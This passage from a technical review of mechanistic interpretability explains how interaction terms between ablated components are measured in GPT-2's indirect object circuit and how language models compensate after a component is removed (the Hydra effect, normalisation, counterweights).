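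Researchers have seldom measured all the terms for triples in trained models. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) measures them for eight triples of learned features in a model of gene activity, using all seven ablation combinations on 200 cells each. Earlier work by Kendiukhov on 20 pairs had found that the joint effect was always below the sum of the separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74, and the shortfall was larger for triples. The paper interprets this shortfall as redundancy, which the measurements do not establish. When components can replace one another, removing them together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as in the OR circuit. A joint effect below the sum means that the two ablations do overlapping damage, which also happens when one feature depends on the other.

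Most circuits have too many subsets of components to compute the full expansion. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have 325 pairs, 2,600 triples and about 67 million subsets in all. Noising every subset on 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 67 billion runs. The full set of 144 heads in GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but 487,344 triples.

Treating a whole group of heads as one component reduces the number of runs needed. Measuring the cross-interaction of two groups takes four runs: one intact, one with only the first group noised, one with only the second noised, and one with both noised. The result equals the sum of xINT over every subset that has members in both groups, so it can be accurate without showing which heads are responsible.

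### INT and xINT have opposite signs

An AND relation gives a positive INT and a negative xINT, and an OR relation gives the reverse. In the previous section's toy network, where the score is M × B, noising M lowers the score by 3 when B is clean and by 1 when B is corrupted. INT is the first drop minus the second, which is 2, and xINT is the second minus the first, which is −2. Both measure how much more M contributes when B is clean.

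We can combine the two kinds of interaction by splitting each noising effect into PIE and INT:

E(C) = Σ PIE(M) + Σ INT(M) + Σ xINT(T)

For the toy network, this gives (1 + 2) + (2 + 2) − 2 = 5. The interaction between M and B appears in the INT of each, so the sum counts it twice, and subtracting xINT removes one copy.

INT and xINT are exact opposites only when two components make up the whole network. In a real model, a head's INT compares it with everything else on the corrupted input, while a pair's xINT compares two heads with everything else clean. A head with a large INT may therefore have almost no cross-interaction with the specific head a researcher suspects it interacts with.

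### Knocking out the circuit and everything else

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the group method to compare the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit with the other 118 heads. The table gives the average fall in logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

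The two separate effects sum to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is −2.52 after allowing for rounding. Noising all the heads did less harm than noising the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts cannot explain the average. Shi and colleagues made a related observation in 2024 for connections between components.

Noising the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already noised. So these heads help the intact model but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised. The experiment does not show which of the heads do this.

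The total effect of all heads is the sum of four terms. The single effects of the circuit heads add up to 5.66, and interactions within the circuit subtract 0.91. The other heads as a group add 1.44, and the interaction between the two groups subtracts 2.52. A list of the 26 single effects accounts for only the first term.

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the behaviour survives. The lost behaviour is the joint effect of the outside heads, here 1.44. This effect includes 118 single effects and all the cross-interactions among those heads, so single-head scores cannot predict it. Adding a head to the circuit removes its single effect and every xINT term that involves it from the joint effect, so a larger circuit can be less faithful than a smaller one.

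Positive and negative terms can also cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit may appear to recover all of the performance because it includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones. They call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to measure KL divergence, which penalises any change in the model's whole output distribution, but this also picks up many changes unrelated to the task.

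Faithfulness tests a circuit while the circuit itself is intact. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add a second score, which they call kill, for the damage done by patching the circuit. They divide both scores by the effect of patching all candidate components:

faithfulness = 1 − E(outside) / E(all)

kill = E(circuit) / E(all)

If the circuit and the rest did not interact, E(circuit) and E(outside) would add up to E(all), and the two scores would be equal. In general,

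kill − faithfulness = −xINT(circuit, outside) / E(all)

For the knockout above, these formulas give a faithfulness of 0.61 and a kill score of 1.29. The difference, 0.68, is the cross-interaction as a share of the total effect, so researchers who report both scores have already measured this interaction.

### Interactions between groups of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured selected pairs within the circuit. The S-inhibition heads rely on the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads to detect the repeated name. xINT is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of these earlier heads, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

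The S-inhibition head L8H6 and the induction head L5H5 have the largest value. Noising L8H6 has an effect of 1.214 in the intact model but only 0.711 once L5H5 is noised. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such serial dependence as an AND gate, and the sign of the value is consistent with that. The gate is only partial, however. In a true AND gate, noising L8H6 would have no effect once L5H5 was noised, but more than half of the effect remains, probably because other heads also signal the repetition.

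The early MLP layers in the year task follow a similar pattern, with exceptions. Hanna and colleagues described them as a chain in which each layer relies on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A pure chain would give negative cross-interactions. MLP0 has a negative xINT with each of the next three layers (−0.286, −0.391 and −0.361), and MLP1 has a slightly negative one with MLP3 (−0.039). But MLP2 has a positive xINT with both MLP1 (+0.216) and MLP3 (+0.134). Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP2 partly compensates for the other two layers. Nobody had tested these pairs before, so there are no independent results to compare with these.

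#### Two kinds of backup

The table shows that noising the three name movers increases the effect of only some backup name movers. If the backups formed an OR gate with the name movers, the effect of every backup head should grow. They should be the best example of such a gate, since they are supposed to take over when the name movers are gone.

| Backup head | INT | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers noised | xINT with the name movers |
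|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| L11H9 | +0.015 | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | +0.181 | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H10 | −0.368 | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |

Removing the name movers strongly changes the effects of L10H2 and L11H2, and L11H2 switches from harming the answer to helping it. L10H10 has the most negative INT of the eight heads, which suggests that it overlaps with something, but removing the name movers hardly changes its effect. So its overlap must be with other parts of the network, which nobody has identified.

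The way Wang and colleagues chose these heads may explain part of the disagreement. They knocked out the name movers, then picked the heads that had a large enough direct effect. A head could pass this test even if the knockout had not changed it. Direct effects also leave out the responses of later heads, while the effects in the table include them.

Pair scores cannot replace group scores here either. L10H10 has an xINT of +0.050 with the name mover L9H9 alone, but −0.015 with the three name movers together. For L10H2, xINT rises from +0.146 to +0.260.

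Still, the two groups do interact. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that noising the three name movers together changes the score by only 0.28 out of 2.57, and that the effects of name movers and backups together are far from additive, while those of a random set of equal size are roughly additive. *Slaying the Hydra* measured each group with and without holding later heads at their clean values. When later heads could respond, patching the name movers lowered performance by 0.14 and patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. When Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues averaged over random choices of later heads to hold fixed, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

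#### Harm that depends on other heads

Negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive xINT, from +0.112 to +0.630. These heads do opposite things, so it would be wrong to read the positive values as a gate in which either head can do the other's job. With L8H6 noised, the effect of noising the negative name mover L10H7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62, and that of L11H10 from −0.83 to −0.41. The negative name movers therefore lower the right answer's score about half as much without L8H6, probably because S-inhibition heads direct them, like the ordinary name movers, to the right name, whose score they then lower.

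This is serial dependence again, but with the opposite sign. Removing an earlier head brings a later head's effect closer to zero. If the later head helps, its effect falls and xINT is negative, and if it harms, its effect rises and xINT is positive. A researcher therefore needs to know the sign of each head's own effect to interpret the sign of the pair's xINT. L10H7 also depends on the name movers, and noising them changes its effect from −1.25 to +0.27, so it then helps the answer.

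The AND and OR gates of Heimersheim and Nanda describe helpful components whose effects keep the same sign. They fit the S-inhibition heads and their inputs, and they fit L10H2 reasonably well. They do not cover a head such as L11H2 or L10H7, which helps in one condition and harms in another.

#### The same pair in different contexts

Each pair value above comes from a model in which all other heads are clean. To test whether a pair's interaction depends on the other heads, Aghilar and colleagues took ten heads from the circuit and mean-ablated all 1,024 combinations of them. This gives 256 contexts for each pair, one for each combination of the other eight heads. They recorded the strongest synergy (negative xINT), where two heads add more together than separately, and the strongest redundancy (positive xINT), where they add less.

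| Pair of roles | Number of pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and previous token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |

The first two rows agree with the serial dependence that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found with a different kind of ablation. The third and fourth rows fit the circuit's description, in which induction heads use the output of previous token heads, and duplicate token and induction heads signal the repetition by separate routes. The name movers show both patterns, depending on which other heads are working. The paper describes pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but in its own numbers synergy is larger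 than redundancy for both kinds of same-role pair.

These figures are maxima over 256 contexts, so one unusual combination of heads can determine them, and noise pushes them upwards. The effects of single heads also vary widely with context. Restoring L8H6 raises the logit difference by 0.32 to 1.82, depending on which of the other nine heads are working. Restoring the name mover L9H6 can raise it by as much as 0.19 or lower it by as much as 1.21. This variation comes from xINT terms, including those of three or more heads, so a single pairwise value is not enough to establish how two heads are related.

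### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the gate idea to a whole circuit by classifying its edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. Edges that lead into the same component may form an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate. In an ADDER gate, the edges' effects add.

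The toy model has one layer and two heads. For the AND and OR gates, each head adds 1 to a sum x. The function ReLU(x − 1) gives an AND gate because it outputs 1 only when x is 2, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives an OR gate. For the ADDER gate, the heads write 1 and 1.5, and the output is their sum. Removing the first head lowers the output by 1, removing the second lowers it by 1.5, and removing both lowers it by 2.5.

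Since noising can miss OR gates and denoising can miss AND gates, Chen and colleagues find one circuit with each method and compare the two:

- edges found only by noising are AND edges
- edges found only by denoising are OR edges
- edges found by both are ADDER edges

In a test on the indirect object task, edges labeled AND, OR and ADDER behaved on average as their labels suggest. The test measured KL divergence after removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more than removing one.

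The gates also explain why some search methods return a different circuit each time. A greedy search tests edges one by one and removes each edge whose removal makes little difference. In an OR gate, it removes whichever edge it tests first and must then keep the other. Methods that learn which edges to keep also find only one of the two, and which one depends on their starting values. Methods that estimate every edge's effect from gradients in the intact model find neither. Chen and colleagues learned circuits of 5,000 edges across 30 random seeds. The circuits learned by noising alone differed from one another by about 510 more edges than those learned by combining noising and denoising.

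The smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour needs all AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs all OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate. Faithfulness and kill are therefore best served by different circuits, even in a network of perfect gates. In the real models tested in *Slaying the Hydra*, a rival method that trains by patching everything outside the circuit did better on faithfulness in 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, while the method of Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, which trains by patching the circuit itself, did better on kill in 12 of them.

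In the indirect object circuit, Chen and colleagues found that AND gates usually combine heads with different functions, such as the S-inhibition and induction heads that the name movers both need. OR gates almost always combine heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates often involve MLP layers and contribute the most to the output, which suggests that much of the circuit is close to additive.

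The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the denoising circuit is much smaller than the noising circuit, many ADDER edges get the label AND, and if it is much larger, many get the label OR. Chen and colleagues assume that circuits of equal size are correctly aligned. They also measure damage by KL divergence, which is never negative and so doesn't distinguish edges that harm the answer from edges that help. In one of their AND gates, an induction head needs input from a duplicate token head. This is hard to reconcile with the redundancy Aghilar and colleagues found between those two roles, although the first study removed edges and the second removed whole heads.

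### Searching over sets of components

Another approach scores sets of components directly, without classifying the interactions inside them. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues give every head an adjustable weight, draw random sets of heads according to the weights, patch each set, and raise the weights of heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large to reveal effects that need several heads, then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest. The compute needed for this training does not grow with the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, versus 97 minutes for noising every head separately. On the two smaller models, it was slower than noising.

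They tested it on five tasks in each of three models, with scores that give more weight to small circuits. Training on shrinking sets beat training on single heads in all three models, but a plain ranking of heads by their exact noising effects did almost as well. With one setting per model, the set method averaged 0.65 on kill against 0.64 for the ranking, and both averaged 0.59 on faithfulness. Choosing the best setting for each task raised the set method's averages to 0.67 on kill and 0.61 on faithfulness. So far, accounting for cross-interactions has helped much more in explaining what heads do than in choosing which ones to remove.

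### Averaging over many prompts

The expansion so far compares a clean prompt with one corrupted prompt. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) compares the clean prompt with a distribution of prompts.

Their main example is the function f = xy. On a particular prompt the inputs are x₀ and y₀. Over the reference distribution, x has the mean μx and y has the mean μy. The value on this prompt splits into four parts:

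x₀y₀ = E[xy] + (x₀ − μx)μy + (y₀ − μy)μx + [(x₀ − μx)(y₀ − μy) − Cov(x, y)]

The first part is the average of f over the distribution (E[ ] means an average). The second is the contribution of x₀ when y is average, and the third is the contribution of y₀ when x is average. The last part, the Wick product, is the interaction, which measures how far x and y depart from their means together on this prompt, beyond what is expected from their covariance.

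The same method works for any function f of two inputs, with the interaction defined as

f(x₀, y₀) − E_y[f(x₀, y)] − E_x[f(x, y₀)] + 2E_x E_y[f] − E_xy[f]

In E_x E_y, x and y come from different prompts, while in E_xy they come from the same prompt. If f is linear, the interaction is zero. With more inputs, there is one term for every subset of them, as in the expansion into xINT terms.

MacLeod and colleagues also define an average interaction, the generalized covariance:

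K(x, y) = E_xy[f] − E_x E_y[f]

It measures how much the average output depends on drawing x and y from the same prompt. For f = xy, it is the covariance of x and y.

The toy network M × B shows how these quantities relate to INT. Half the time the prompt is the clean one, with M = 2 and B = 3, and half the time it is the corrupted one, with M = 1 and B = 1. The average score is 3.5 when M and B come from the same prompt and 3 when they are drawn separately, so K is 0.5. This is a quarter of INT, as it is for any function when there are two equally likely prompts. The clean prompt's score of 6 is the sum of the average (3.5), the term for M (1), the term for B (1.5) and the Wick product (0). The Wick product is zero even though M and B interact, because they always rise and fall together and the average already includes the effect of their interaction. If M and B varied independently, the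 average would be 3 and the Wick product would be 0.5.

An interaction of zero on one prompt therefore does not show that two components act independently. MacLeod and colleagues prove that the Wick product's average over prompts is always zero, so researchers studying typical behaviour need to use K instead.

For three inputs, the average output splits into five terms, one for each way of dividing the inputs into groups that come from the same prompt. They include

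K(x, y, z) = E_xyz − E_x E_yz − E_y E_xz − E_z E_xy + 2E_x E_y E_z

where each expression is an average of f. The number of terms grows even faster than the number of subsets. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets but 115,975 such groupings.

Researchers can apply this to components by rewriting the network as a tree in which every path from the input gets its own copy of the prompt. They can then change the prompt for one path and keep it for the others. In a companion post, MacLeod and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues in effect measured a generalized covariance when they found the backup name movers. In their reading, x is the input to the name movers and y is the input to the backup heads. The match is loose because Wang and colleagues resampled one of the two and knocked out the other.

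In the post, MacLeod and colleagues also propose using interactions to monitor models, though they offer this as a direction for research and have not tested it. Developers could measure the interactions in a model on data they have checked thoroughly, then look for new interactions once the model is in use. For example, two components might each contribute about as much as before but combine in a way that never occurred in the checked data.

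## Compensation and normalisation after a component is removed

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers, the heads that write the answer in the indirect object task. They mean-ablated the three name movers they had already found all at once, and the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%.

After the name movers were removed, the right answer's score came mainly from heads that had previously added only a little to it. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, choosing those that had no other role in the circuit and a direct effect above 2%. Four of the eight attend to the name that is not repeated and copy it, as the name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The direct effects of the two negative name movers also became less harmful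 to the score.

### From direct effect to ablation effect

When a researcher replaces the output of a head in a middle layer, the logit loses the head's direct effect. Later components may also write something different, and the divisor in the last step changes. The logit reflects all three:

fall in logit = lost direct effect − gain from later components − gain from normalisation

Self-repair is the sum of the two gains. When it is positive, the ablation effect is smaller than the direct effect. Either gain can be negative, in which case the removal does extra damage.

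The residual stream is additive, but as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, every later layer may still write a different vector after an intervention, mostly because of the nonlinear functions in the MLPs and the normalisation steps.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of compensation in Chinchilla 7B. They recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked answer before and after ablating each layer.

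"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which ablating an attention layer made one later attention layer contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the preferred answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

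To measure the whole response, they add up the changes in all later layers:

compensatory effect = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

Compensation is clearest between the early and last layers, because early layers have almost no direct effect to restore and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation accounts for 92% of the variance across prompts. That figure measures how predictable the response is. The slope of the line gives the share of the loss restored, and it is below 1 for every layer after the 13th. At middle layers, the response restores about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 lowers the logit by about 0.3.

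### Takeover and reduced erasure

A later component can compensate by taking over a job or by ceasing to work against the component that is now missing. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy circuits. In both, a component x copies the input u, and a later component f responds to it:

output = x + f

In the erasure circuit, f = −x, so f cancels whatever x writes. In the self-repair circuit, f writes nothing while x is working and writes u once x is removed. The table shows both circuits for u = 2.

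| Circuit | f with x working | Output with x working | f with x removed | Output with x removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In both circuits, x has a direct effect of 2 and an ablation effect of 0, and the compensatory effect is 2. In the erasure circuit, the ablation effect is 0 because f cancels x's contribution in the intact network, so x makes no net difference to the output. In the self-repair circuit, x supplies the whole output of the intact network, and the ablation effect is 0 because f replaces that contribution when x is removed. A researcher has to look at what f writes in the intact run to tell the two circuits apart.

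The remainder can't be used to tell the erasure and self-repair circuits apart either, because it is +2 in both. In the erasure circuit, removing x alone changes nothing, removing f alone raises the output by 2 (a drop of −2), and removing both changes nothing, so the remainder is 0 − (0 − 2) = +2. In the self-repair circuit, removing either component alone changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 2, so the remainder is 2 − (0 + 0) = +2. In each case the remainder equals the amount by which f's contribution rises when x is removed. Compensation by a later component can therefore produce the positive cross-interactions described in the previous section.

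In Chinchilla, how much of the response comes from attention layers and how much from MLPs depends on the depth of the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, attention layers accounted for much more of the response. By layer 22, the MLP response was considerably more predictive, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came from MLPs erasing less. The 92% figure is therefore mostly evidence of reduced erasure, and provides little evidence that attention layers compensate for one another.

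### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether repair also occurs when they remove one head at a time on ordinary text. They resample-ablated the heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data and repeated the experiment in models from the GPT-2 and Llama families. They define

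self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token, and the output that replaces it has no direct effect. If nothing else in the network changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed repair on average, but it was usually incomplete. For the same head, repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the direct effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, that effect barely predicted how much the logit would change. Rushing and Nanda therefore doubt that a single mechanism or simple rule explains repair. Their results are much less regular than the linear relationship at Chinchilla's layer 23, but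 they removed heads instead of layers and used much more varied text.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" traces part of the repair to individual MLP neurons that erase less of a head's effect when the head is ablated. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the measured repair is 0.7. On more than 40% of the tokens where one Llama-7B head's direct effect was largest, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of that effect.

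The neurons that compensated most varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their effects partly cancelled out, so the few neurons that compensated most do not account for the whole response.

Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is a manageable problem for finding circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their effects may leave them at the top of the ranking. The risk is greater for heads near the cut-off, and on narrow tasks where repair is almost complete, as with the name movers.

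### How normalisation amplifies what is left

Normalisation compensates for some of an ablation's effect even when no later head or MLP responds. LayerNorm divides its input vector by the standard deviation of the vector's entries, and RMSNorm divides by their root mean square. If an ablation shortens the vector, the divisor shrinks, so whatever remains in the vector is scaled up.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with no heads or MLPs after it. Let r be the final residual vector and w the direction of the correct token, so that the logit is r·w/S. The ablation changes the head's output by Δh. Measured with the original divisor, the change in direct effect is ΔDE = Δh·w/S. The new logit is

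(r + Δh)·w / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term amplifies the logit that was already there, and the second slightly amplifies the loss. Subtracting ΔDE from both sides shows how much of the change counts as self-repair:

repair from normalisation = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

The table works this out for a logit of 10 and a head with a direct effect of 0.5, so that ΔDE is −0.5.

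| S/S′ | Amplified logit | Amplified loss | Change in logit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | +0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1.06 | +0.60 | −0.53 | +0.07 | 0.57 |

A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the loss, because the divisor scales the whole logit and the head supplied only a small part of it. With a 6% change, removing a helpful head raises the logit.

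How much the vector shrinks when a head is removed depends mainly on the direction of the head's output. Suppose the vector has length 100 and the head's output has length 5. If the output points the same way as the rest of the vector, removing it leaves a length of 95, and the ratio of old length to new is about 1.05. If the output is at right angles to the rest, removing it leaves a length of 99.87, and the ratio is about 1.001. Rushing and Nanda suggest that heads with a large direct effect are often aligned with the rest of the stream, because other components are predicting the same token.

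Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of repair, but they did not measure that share directly. For each token, they divided the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. They then averaged over the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, which gave around 30% in many layers. Without the limits, a few extreme values dominated the average. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect is substantial rather than as a precise estimate.

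### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The choice of replacement activation affects how much the residual stream shrinks, and therefore how much repair researchers find. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation divisor decreased on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. A plausible reason is that zero ablation adds nothing back, while mean ablation adds back an average of vectors that point in different directions, which is shorter than a typical one.

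Pythia's heads and MLPs run in parallel within each layer, so only the normalisation can respond to a change in the last layer's heads. Even so, zero-ablating one of these heads raised the correct token's logit on some tokens where the head had been raising it. The ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream by about 5%. In GPT-2 small, zero-ablating one last-layer head had a similarly strong effect, while for another head all three ablation methods changed the normalisation divisor by similar amounts.

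Mean and resample ablation also measure different things. McGrath and colleagues note that mean ablation averages the activations, while resample ablation averages the effects. The two methods agree if the later computation is linear, but generally not otherwise.

Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation divisor during the ablation. Freezing the divisor removes this source of repair from the measurement, but the result then describes a network that does not renormalise, unlike the one under study.

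### Models without normalisation

Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation problem from GPT-2 itself by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average. They made the replacements one at a time and fine-tuned the model after each. Replacing them all at once broke the model. The resulting models, from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, predicted text slightly worse, with a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best ordinary version on a filtered test set.

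In these models a component's direct effect is exact, as the first section described. Fine-tuning alone does not make direct effects exact. A control version of GPT-2 small had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms, and the error in its direct effects was 58%, higher than in the original model.

Without LayerNorm, the attention softmax and the MLPs are still nonlinear, so later layers can still compensate for a removed component by taking over its role or erasing less. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch without running it. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for many of its errors, but the estimates were no better in the models without it. Measuring self-repair in those models would show how much of it disappears with normalisation.

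The experiment also showed that normalisation helps control the model's confidence. The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which affect all logits about equally. Ablating any of the top three made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. These neurons work by changing LayerNorm's divisor, so direct effects computed with a fixed divisor don't include their influence.

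### How repair changes with model size

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the right name in the indirect object task and raise its score. They then measured how much of the repair came from each of three sources: less suppression by heads that lower the predicted name's score, larger contributions from all other heads and MLPs, and the change in normalisation.

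In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, which leaves 0.14, or about 14% of the total, for normalisation. This is less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures measure different things.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They removed a similar amount of direct effect from each. In further runs, they fixed selected heads at their outputs from the intact model so that those heads could not respond to the removal. The table gives the results in logits on 2,000 prompts, and a negative number means the model did better after the removal.

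| Model | Lost direct effect | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models made up for the entire loss, while the 6.9B and 12B models made up for only about a third of it. One reason is that the larger models had less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, the suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model.

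Backup heads still respond in the 12B model, since preventing them from responding increases the fall from 0.58 to 0.88. But the direct effects of all the responding heads changed by a net of only 0.07 logits. A small net repair like this can hide large changes in both directions, because the sum includes heads whose changes made things worse. The sum also leaves out the responding heads' effects on later components. The harmful changes can be large. In the 2.8B model, the logit difference fell by 1.77 with both groups of heads held, twice the direct effect that Gupta and colleagues had removed.

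Repair also occurs when researchers damage heads without removing them. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to four bits, using deliberately crude settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With better settings, the share of the lost direct effect that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model.

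These results do not show that large models in general repair less. Gupta and colleagues studied only one templated task. When McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, it made up for about 70% of the loss on factual prompts.

### Counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that respond when another is removed were already working in the intact model, though the word "backup" suggests that they switch on at that point. The study had four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

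Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their activation in steps. They paired each statement with an opposite version and defined a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core neuron keeps its own activation, at λ = −1 it takes its activation from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between. For most of the later neurons and directions they examined, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

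contribution = own + γ × λ

A later neuron with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, so it opposes the verdict. It contributes 1 when the core signal is removed and 4 when the signal is reversed. The neuron follows the same rule in all three cases, but an experimenter who compared only the intact and ablated models would see it change from harmful to helpful and might conclude that a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

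Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict two doses in between. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not apply to other components, because they chose the 81 for having weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The response is smooth across the intermediate doses, but other smooth curves might fit just as well. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off.

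Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. This does not directly contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing an activation with one from the opposite statement does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

Reduced erasure and takeover are separate mechanisms in the toy circuits, but a single counterweight can do both. It opposes the signal at first, then supports the answer once the signal is weak enough. The negative name mover L10H7 does this in the indirect object task. Of the ten heads from that task that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

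The dose scale may also explain why repair looks so irregular. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false version. The halfway point is 3, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −3, far beyond a reversal. If the two activations were 1 and −1, zero would be the halfway point and the dose would be 0. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, though not for every pair, and with resample ablation the dose depends on the prompt that supplies the activation. The same rule could produce very different amounts of repair from one prompt to the next. So far, Ahmad and colleagues have shown this rule only for prompts with a clear opposite, which ordinary text usually lacks.

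### Why networks repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation results from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might teach it to keep backup components. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not necessary, because Chinchilla 7B compensates for removed components and was trained without any form of dropout. Dropout may still have contributed in models that used it.

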